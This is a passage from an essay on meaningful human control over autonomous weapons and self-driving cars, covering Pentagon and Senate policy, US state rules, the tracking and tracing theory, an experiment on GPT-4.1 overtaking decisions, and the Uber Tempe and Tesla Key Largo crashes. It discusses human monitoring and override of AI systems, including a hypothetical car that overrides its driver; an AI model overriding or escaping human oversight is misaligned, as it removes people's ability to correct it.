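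Military doctrine is moving in the same direction. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon approved new targeting principles in April 2026 without announcing them. According to their chapter on the future, humans initiating actions will give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. In Firlej and Taeihagh's terms, the human would move from in the loop to on the loop and perhaps out of it. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the chapter, which concerns future systems.

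Congress may move in the opposite direction. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, monitoring data for the people in charge and records of how the system selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The same draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its sponsors evidently saw no conflict between human judgment and more autonomy. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that in mid-November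 Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final bill. The bill's prospects were uncertain.

Control by design also needs people to carry it out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps to teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered a small sample of more than 300 projects, some of those surveyed were at an early stage, and the principles come from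 a memo, which has less force than a directive. Still, if control is supposed to come from design and testing, an official who does not know whether monitoring will continue cannot say much about how well people control the system.

### A driver, a remote operator or nobody

In AV 3.0, by contrast, the Transportation Department prepared for cars without human drivers. Many federal safety standards assumed that someone in the car could control it, and their test procedures relied on this. The department proposed to let "driver" and "operator" include an automated system, and to consider exceptions to standards that made sense only with a human driver. It still saw safety drivers as a useful secondary protection in road tests, but did not expect manufacturers to rely on them once the technology had matured.

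In 2018 this left most of the detail to the states. Federal law prevents a state from enforcing a vehicle safety standard that differs from a federal one, but Washington had issued no binding standard for automated driving, so the states filled the space with their own rules. Firlej and Taeihagh found four approaches:

- New Jersey, New Hampshire, Montana and others did not address whether the car needed a human driver.
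- Illinois, Connecticut and the District of Columbia required a licensed driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and a manual override.
- California allowed an empty car but required a link to a remote operator.
- Florida, Michigan, Tennessee, Arizona and Georgia did not require a human driver in the vehicle.

A taxi with nobody at the wheel would have been unlawful under the Illinois rule, however well it drove. California allowed such a taxi, but the manufacturer had to monitor its cars continuously and keep two-way communication with them, and a remote operator, who might watch several cars at once, had to take over if needed. California also required a data recorder that preserved the car's speed, direction and location before a crash. Florida had amended its law to allow cars with no human driver inside and, like California, required manufacturers to get a permit, but Arizona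 required no permit.

States that no longer required a human driver generally wanted the car to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself after a malfunction, for instance by pulling over. No state tested whether the software could recognise pedestrians and traffic signs, which Firlej and Taeihagh compare to a missing eye test. The states also did not require independent assessors to review manufacturers' safety procedures. Control by design on the road therefore depended largely on companies' own testing and on voluntary standards.

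The survey stops in 2018, so it is good evidence of how legislators reasoned when they first had to decide whether a car needs a human, but not of what a taxi company must do in California or Florida in December 2026. A binding federal standard for automated driving, whether strict or permissive, could override state rules on how the vehicles must perform.

### Whether control by design is common ground

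Firlej and Taeihagh find both direct control and control by design in both fields, and they compare California's system with the Pentagon's because each relies on a tested machine with a human as the last resort. The systems are alike in that engineers can use many of the same methods to find out whether a weapon or a car behaves predictably, and both machines need a safe response to failure, such as breaking off an attack or pulling over. The Senate committee's records of target selection would help investigators in roughly the way a data recorder does after a crash.

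But the typology's definition of control by design does not fit the cars. Firlej and Taeihagh describe its main form as the capabilities that *allow human operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment*. They report that neither AV 3.0 nor the states required such capabilities in a car's design. A driverless car could therefore pass all of the states' design rules and still fail the definition. Weapon designers had to leave room for a person's judgment, which car designers were trying to make unnecessary.

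If we repair the definition by counting designers' decisions as human control, such as the choice of a car's operational design domain, then lifts are under human control too, because people make similar decisions about them. If careful engineering is enough, every properly tested machine is under human control, and the requirement rules out only carelessness. That may be a good rule for lifts and cars, but it doesn't protect what the campaign against autonomous weapons set out to protect.

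The two policies also set different standards for success. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Because this standard refers to a human decision, a weapon can fail by hitting a lawful target that nobody meant to attack. The states judged a car by whether it obeyed traffic law and avoided crashes, which can be checked without asking what anyone intended.

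The American record is weak evidence that the weapons requirement extends to cars. The Pentagon's directive does not cover them, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It excludes even a self-driving army supply lorry, though the same department owns the lorry and the weapons. The old vehicle standards presupposed a human driver, but the Transportation Department treated this as an assumption to relax, not as a protection owed to the public. The comparison also does not show that any state took its rules from the Pentagon.

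California's remote operator rule comes closest to the weapons requirement, since it called for a human who could intervene even when the car was empty. But Firlej and Taeihagh found that the states were interested mainly in safety and saw the human driver as a temporary backup. Legislators with that aim would have no reason to keep requiring an operator once the cars had proved just as safe without one.

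## A philosophical theory of control, tested on cars

If even a lift can count as being under human control, a theory that accepts control from a distance has to explain which machines are not, and why. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered such a theory, starting with weapons and ending with cars. They included cars because, they argued, human control and accountability matter wherever life and physical integrity are at stake, and a transport accident can affect someone's life as much as a military operation can.

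### Control as a condition of responsibility

The theory begins with human responsibility. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if they had "guidance control" over it, even if their decision had ordinary physical causes. Guidance control has two parts. First, the process behind the decision must respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason to act differently would lead to a different action in a fairly wide range of circumstances. A person with agoraphobia who sees that they ought to go out and help someone in the street, but can't leave the house, doesn't meet this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, in the sense that they accept that others will judge them for its results. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still open to blame for the result.

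Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. They then ask Fischer and Ravizza's two questions about the whole system, including the software, its users, the surroundings and the rules.

The first question becomes the *tracking* condition: the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Its behaviour must vary with those reasons and with the facts that bear on them, but it need not understand them. The test is counterfactual, an idea the authors took from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A car that stopped for pedestrians only at marked crossings would have the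 same defect, however good its record on streets where everyone used them.

The second question becomes the *tracing* condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. It is not enough for different people to understand different parts of this. Suppose that programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap even though nobody intends any misuse.

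Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics that the military robots of 2018 could not track the distinctions the law of war requires on a changing battlefield. But they rejected the view that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Responsibility often comes from an earlier choice, as it does when a drunk driver who can no longer drive properly causes a crash. They also thought existing NATO targeting procedures were not enough, because a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon.

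A car must track different reasons. It must always obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, and sometimes the unwritten conventions that road users rely on, but not one driver's eccentric interpretation of them. Engineers can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing the road. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

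### A scale of reasons

This left open how to sort the many reasons that people have for wanting a car to do something. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, addressed that problem for dual-mode cars, which switch between human and automated driving. They began with the psychologist John Michon's three levels of driving: strategic, tactical and operational. On Michon's model, a person might count as controlling a car merely by choosing where it goes, which they thought demanded too little. They added norms and values, and arranged all the reasons by how closely each one bears on the car's behaviour:

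| Reason | Example | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and social | Obey traffic law, help crash victims | Society, government |
| Strategic | Get home safely | Driver or passenger |
| Tactical | Overtake, change lane | Driver |
| Operational | Brake, steer right | Driver |

The reasons at the bottom are "proximal" and those at the top "distal". More distal reasons come earlier and are more complex. The plan to go home, for example, comes before each turn and contains all of them. As for time, only the order matters, not the length of the delay. A rover on Mars may respond to a steering command some 14 minutes late, but the command is still the most proximal reason for its turn.

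Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system, drove into a lorry crossing its path. The car was fully responsive to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But it did not respond adequately to his more distal aim of arriving alive, because it did not detect the lorry and could neither recognise that he was not going to intervene nor pull over in time. They concluded that more automation can increase meaningful human control if it makes the car respond better to what people want overall.

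They illustrated this with a simple policy. The car ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then follows the most proximal of those that remain. In one of their stories, Lucy insists on driving home herself in fog, and the car takes over just long enough to swerve around a wreck. In the other, John reaches the same wreck and wants to drive on. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty of rescue ranks above his plan to get home. On this theory, John's car is under human control even when it overrides him.

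### Passing a cyclist

Lucy's case is easy because all the reasons are hers and she would presumably endorse the result. Researchers at Delft have studied tracking using a harder, more ordinary case. A Tesla came up behind a cyclist on a narrow road and followed for a long time because it was not allowed to cross the double solid lines into the opposite lane, although that lane was visibly empty.

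Several people have reasons that the car might track. The passenger wants to arrive. The cyclist does not want the car to squeeze past, but may not want it close behind for half a minute either. A driver stuck behind the Tesla wants it to pass the cyclist. The road authority painted the line, presumably to prevent head-on collisions. The carmaker has an interest in not selling software that breaks the law.

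Under the policy that stopped John, the car should wait behind the cyclist, because the passenger's wish to overtake is tactical and traffic law is more distal. In the interviews reported in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), specialists in automated vehicles justified following the cyclist mainly by the rules and by safety. They gave a wider range of reasons for overtaking, including efficiency, comfort and how road users interact. According to the later study described below, a clear majority of the experts recommended overtaking.

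One could defend the policy by appealing to a still more distal reason, safety, since the line exists to protect it and crossing into an empty lane may not threaten it. But then programmers could set aside any traffic rule whenever they judged that its purpose did not apply. The scale orders reasons by distance, not by weight. It also has no obvious place for the cyclist's discomfort, which is as immediate as the passenger's impatience but is felt by someone outside the car.

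It is probably best for the car to wait and for the legislature to write an exception. A human driver who crosses the line makes one decision on one road, but a company that programs its cars to cross is adopting a policy of breaking the law. Neither the cyclist nor the oncoming driver has had any say in that policy.

### Whether a model responds to the reasons it receives

Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, turned the cyclist case into an experiment on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and which some engineers want to use for driving decisions. They gave three OpenAI models a simulated view of the road, a description of the traffic and the choice between overtaking and staying behind. The car had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds. In some runs they added 13 kinds of reason drawn from the expert interviews, such as safety, legality,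 comfort and fairness, with an instruction that avoiding physical harm always came first. They ran each combination 30 times and counted how often the model chose to overtake:

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, and think step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, and compare both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

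So the reasons changed the decision, at least in the larger models. The researchers then added an oncoming vehicle, varied the circumstances, and told GPT-4.1 to compare both options. Increasing the time before a collision with that vehicle from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds multiplied the odds of overtaking by about 20, and a vehicle waiting behind multiplied them by almost 4. But telling the model that the passenger was in a hurry cut the odds by more than half, and the time spent behind the cyclist had no detectable effect.

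The length of the explanation the researchers asked for had the largest effect, though it is nobody's reason for overtaking. When they asked for only a few sentences, the odds of overtaking fell by a factor of about 65. In an earlier test with a car coming the other way, the model overtook in 28 of 30 runs when it could explain itself at any length and in none when it had to be brief. With an empty road, the same restriction raised the number from 23 to 29. This looks like the case of the image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A car whose choice depends on the permitted length of its explanation does not track human reasons reliably, even if the cause is that a shorter answer leaves the model less room to reason, as a hurried person has less time to think.

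The agreement with experts is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers selected the model and instructions that agreed with the experts most often, which partly explains the high agreement. They counted overtaking as the experts' answer even with oncoming traffic, although the experts had recommended it for an empty lane. They also tested models that newer ones had already surpassed, and they say they have not proved that the reasons *caused* the decisions. The experiment does establish that tracking is testable, because an engineer can change one consideration at a time and see whether the decision changes as it should.

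### When people want different things

Tests like this cannot settle whose reasons the car should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human. The reasons may belong to a user, designer, programmer or legislator, and they need not be good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, both conditions are met, because the weapon serves the commander's purpose and the commander is plainly to blame.

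That is a sensible result for blame, but it causes problems for taxis. If a company shortened its cars' following distances to complete more trips, the cars would track the company's reasons perfectly. To say they were out of control, one would have to show that the pedestrians' reasons were the relevant ones. "Relevant reasons" can thus mean the reasons the person in charge actually has, or the reasons that ought to count. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, criticises the tracking condition as ambiguous and argues that it conflicts with theories on which reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they are reasons for anyone, not just for a particular person. A cyclist's risk of injury is a plausible example. If that risk is simply a reason to leave more room, a car could respond to it correctly without tracking anybody's intentions, and it becomes unclear what makes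 the control human.

Defenders can reply that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven claimed only that control is necessary for good behaviour, not that it is sufficient, so a greedy company's taxi can be controlled and still act wrongly. This is consistent, but the requirement alone would give a pedestrian little protection. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that which reasons a car should track is a normative question on which reasonable people and policy-makers may disagree. They see their scale as a way to lay out the disagreement before an engineer settles it by accident. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, hold that societal agreement, not programmers, should set a car's ethical priorities, such as whether to protect passengers or pedestrians in a crash.

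The third answer is the most useful, but it leaves most of the decisions to legislators rather than philosophers. Once a parliament has decided how a car must treat cyclists, the tracking condition mainly requires the car to comply. Where the law doesn't cover a situation, the condition would still require designers to record which people's interests they considered and how the car responds to each.

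### What happens to the human in the seat

Engineers also needed a version of the theory that they could check against a product. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four properties from tracking and tracing:

1. The system has an explicit *moral* operational design domain, which covers where it ought to operate as well as where it can, and it stays within it.
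2. People and software have compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the software does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

They explain the first property with a hammer, which *can* serve as a weapon but ought to be used on nails. The third property is the hardest for driver assistance to meet. A person at the wheel, like the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, may have full authority to brake, but the design of the task can wear down their ability to do it in time.

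Some evidence comes from actual drivers, though it mostly concerns how they feel. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which was Level 2 driver assistance despite the name. Of the 103 interviews, 99 were usable. The researchers searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned both a driving task and safety or trust, and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. It had failed to do so in all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 where they felt safe. Some of the drivers in those 13 passages felt safe because they were ready to take over, including one who kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Others trusted the car's decisions over their own.

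The first result is close to circular, because the researchers used the same remarks to judge whether drivers felt safe and whether the car tracked their reasons. A driver who complains that the car braked dangerously is almost always describing a car that did not do what they wanted. The 13 exceptions are more informative, because they show that people can feel safe in a car that is not tracking their reasons. The participants were also volunteers recruited through social media, testing an early version of the software, and the researchers did not ask what pedestrians or other drivers wanted.

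In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) also measured behaviour. They put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, recruited around Delft University of Technology, in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h, and the drivers could control only the steering. Each drove once manually and eight times with automation, repeatedly overtaking slower traffic on a two-way road. In every automated run, the car steered without warning towards a motorcyclist and would hit them unless the driver intervened.

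Half the automated runs used *haptic shared control*, in which the driver and the automation both push on the steering wheel all the time. The other half used *traded control*, in which a firm enough push gives the driver full authority until they let go for more than a second. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, left more time before a collision and needed less peak force. Ratings of control and cooperation also seemed higher, though the researchers treated that comparison as exploratory. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurements, since the researchers detected drivers' responses differently in the two modes.

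For the theory, the more important finding is that the drivers' sense of control matched their behaviour poorly. George and colleagues had predicted 15 relations between the ratings and the measurements, but the data confirmed only one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them, although the car was following a pre-recorded path and had no ability to understand drivers. Drivers who reacted later reported more control, a significant relation in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The participants also felt highly responsible in both modes, but the researchers had told them that they had to intervene when the car behaved unsafely.

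The study had 24 young participants from one university, so it cannot show which steering system is better, and the paper presents it mainly as a method. It still gives a reason for caution about the tracing condition. Telling people that they are responsible easily makes them aware of their responsibility, but their ability to prevent the crash has to be measured separately.

### A controlled car with nobody in it

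A driverless taxi could meet the theory's conditions more easily than many cars with drivers. Nobody drives or watches the taxi, but it can be under meaningful human control if its operator keeps it to streets where it responds properly to other road users, and if a safety director understands its limits and accepts that the public will hold them responsible. A Level 2 car may fail, even with a licensed driver holding the wheel, if its owner overestimates it and its maker disclaims responsibility.

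This may no longer be the requirement that campaigners proposed for weapons. In 2013 Article 36 asked for informed and accountable people, and for a positive human act to start each individual attack. The theory keeps the first demand and drops the second. Its defenders can reply that the human act never made control meaningful, since an operator who approves by reflex controls nothing. That example shows only that a human decision near the event is not *sufficient* for control. To show that it isn't *necessary*, they need the example of the drunk driver, who is responsible because of an earlier choice.

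The drunk driver example is a good argument about responsibility, so the theory extends the accountability ground from weapons to cars. It does much less to support the dignity ground, which requires a human decision to kill. Campaigners who rely on that ground have reason to say that the theory replaces their requirement, particularly as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that highly autonomous weapons might one day meet the theory's conditions. This weakness matters little for cars, because the dignity ground hardly applies to them.

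A lift passes the test too. The theory's defenders can accept this, because the theory still excludes some machines that a crash record alone would not. A taxi's learned driving software might crash less often than human drivers do, for example, while nobody at the company is in a position to understand its limits. The taxi would fail the tracing condition even though it saves lives. Anyone who would license it anyway regards meaningful human control as one way of making cars safe rather than as a requirement.

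## Two crashes with a human nominally in control

In two fatal American crashes, a person at the wheel had a duty to watch the road and could brake at any time, while automation drove or helped to drive. After the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver and cleared Uber. After the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, a jury assigned the driver two thirds of the responsibility but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. The facts of the two cases differ, but the outcomes differed mostly because the first was decided under criminal law and the second under civil law.

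### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. The system drove a fixed test route by itself, and Vasquez had to take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crossing. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that examines transport accidents, reconstructed what happened from the car's own data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

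| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
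| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the software mishandled the data. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so although she was walking steadily across the road, it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would stay in it. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's test drivers told investigators that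 they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The tracking condition is supposed to rule out this kind of defect.

The failure to brake resulted from a design decision by Uber's engineers, who worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the system waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the opercould act. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. It then braked to its permitted maximum only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

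Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the radars might interfere with one another. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the Volvo system would have worked. But they show how much Uber was relying on the person in the seat to do the emergency braking.

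Vasquez, the backup driver, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving that evening looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

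*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from an Arizona law journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It would not have been reasonable if the alarm had been the only cue, because the alarm came a fifth of a second before the impact and the car needed about two seconds to stop. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road. The NTSB calculated that the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg in plain view under the street lights. An attentive driver could therefore have prevented her death by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds.

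### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures to prevent complacency among them. The division that ran the tests had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second operator from its cars, which allowed it to run more of them. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators using their phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

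The NTSB found two other contributing factors, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision, possibly influenced by drugs, to cross where she did. These findings do not settle who was legally at fault, because the NTSB does not assign blame and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision on charges to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought that Uber had behaved acceptably or only that a prosecution would fail. Polk sent the rest of the case back, and in September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports. In Arizona, that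 offence requires only a gross failure to notice the risk, not awareness of it.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. WSIU reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The defence lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

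Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The family therefore had some civil remedy, but no court ruled on whether Uber was liable.

### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez's lawyer was describing what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had only limited control over what the system did. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice.

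The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. Vasquez was the only person prosecuted, although Uber had designed both the software and the job. But Elish's idea concerns blame that falls on someone with little control, and the NTSB's calculation suggests that Vasquez could have stopped the car. If she was watching television at the wheel, that was also her own choice, and other operators apparently kept their phones away.

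Research on monitoring suggests that she was less able to use her control than the calculation implies. People who supervise a machine that almost never fails stop paying enough attention to it, which psychologists call *automation complacency*. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial work, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the bridge of a passenger ship. The ship, the *Royal Majesty*, ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 after officers trusted a satellite navigation display for more than a day without noticing that its aerial was disconnected.

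The NTSB cites an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) that helps explain when the problem arises. Volunteers using a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engines. They also had to notice when the software missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had a constant failure rate were much worse at noticing missed faults than people whose software had a varying one. When watching the software was their only task, people did it well whether or not the failure rate varied.

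This last result partly supports both lawyers. If Vasquez really had one job, the experiment suggests that a person can do it, at least for a short session in a laboratory. But Uber had given her two, since without a second operator she also had to record unusual events on a tablet. She had already driven the same route 73 times in automated mode and was probably used to nothing going wrong.

As engineers make a system more reliable, its human supervisor becomes complacent and less likely to notice the remaining failures. A rule that relies on supervision, such as one requiring a person in every car, could therefore provide real protection while the cars are unreliable but very little once they improve.

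Companies can reduce the problem. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator had looked away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB thought these measures only began to address the failings it had found. But they show that an operator's ability to keep watching depends heavily on how the employer arranges the work. Vasquez had the authority to brake at any moment, but only Uber could decide how many people were in the car and whether anyone checked on them.

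It was probably fair to blame Vasquez, like the drunk driver, for an earlier choice, but much less fair that she alone faced criminal charges. British law avoids part of this problem by giving the person in the driving seat immunity for how an authorised automated car drives, but that immunity would not cover the supervisor of an unfinished system.

### Key Largo and the verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a production Tesla Model S with its Level 2 Autopilot switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

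McGee settled with the victims and was not a defendant when Angulo and Benavides's estate took Tesla to trial in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee had caused the crash and that no Level 2 system could have prevented it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed the car badly, so they did not have to show that anyone at Tesla controlled it that day. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), their two main complaints about the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads outside its operational design domain and that the car did too little to check that the driver was paying attention. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the system could do.

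In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) reports that this was the first time Tesla had been held partly liable for the misuse of Autopilot. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

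The $42.6 million in compensation and the $200 million in punitive damages rest on different legal grounds. Florida makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Its Supreme Court adopted that rule in 1976, in a case about a pedestrian killed by a reversing road grader, which also had a human driver. The $42.6 million therefore shows that civil law can hold a company liable without proof that anyone there controlled the act. Punitive damages in Florida require intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the $200 million is closer to criminal blame. It is also the part of the verdict that Tesla's supporters have attacked hardest.

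The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the injuries, while punitive damages depend on how the defendant behaved, and a company with a third of the responsibility may still have behaved very badly. The argument that matters is therefore the foundation's other one, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. If the appeal judges accept it, they could overturn the punitive damages and leave the compensation in place.

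Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal court of appeals that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to roughly $127 million. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) to what they saw as a new duty to fit cars with features not standard in the industry.

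The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that the driver was misled and the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was pending then, so the verdict is good evidence of what a jury will accept but not yet settled law.

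Tesla was held liable in civil court partly because the victims were bystanders. According to Marquette University Law School, the person killed in most fatal Autopilot crashes was the driver. In most states, a driver who bore 67% of the fault would collect nothing. Having a human driver can therefore protect the manufacturer in civil cases too, since it may owe a careless driver nothing even if the car was defective.

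### The same death in war

Lawyers would have had far less to work with if a weapon had killed Herzberg or Benavides in an armed conflict:

| Kind of law | On the road | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Gross carelessness can be enough | Intent or knowledge is usually needed |
| Civil claim against the user | Victims can sue the driver and often the driver's employer | State immunity blocks most claims by victims |
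| Product liability | The maker owes compensation if a defect caused the injury | American courts have rejected such claims over combat |

Campaigners cite the responsibility gap as a ground for human control over weapons, but putting a human in charge may not close that gap in criminal law. An operator who supervised an autonomous weapon as inattentively as Vasquez supervised the Volvo might well commit no war crime. Military discipline could still punish the operator, but for neglecting a duty rather than for the deaths. A human in charge of a car is easier to prosecute.

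An incident from 1988 illustrates the other two rows. The crew of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had a computerised air-defence system called Aegis, but the captain authorised the firing. Relatives of the dead sued both the US government and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom authorised force is directed. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million through a settlement with Iran, without accepting legal liability.

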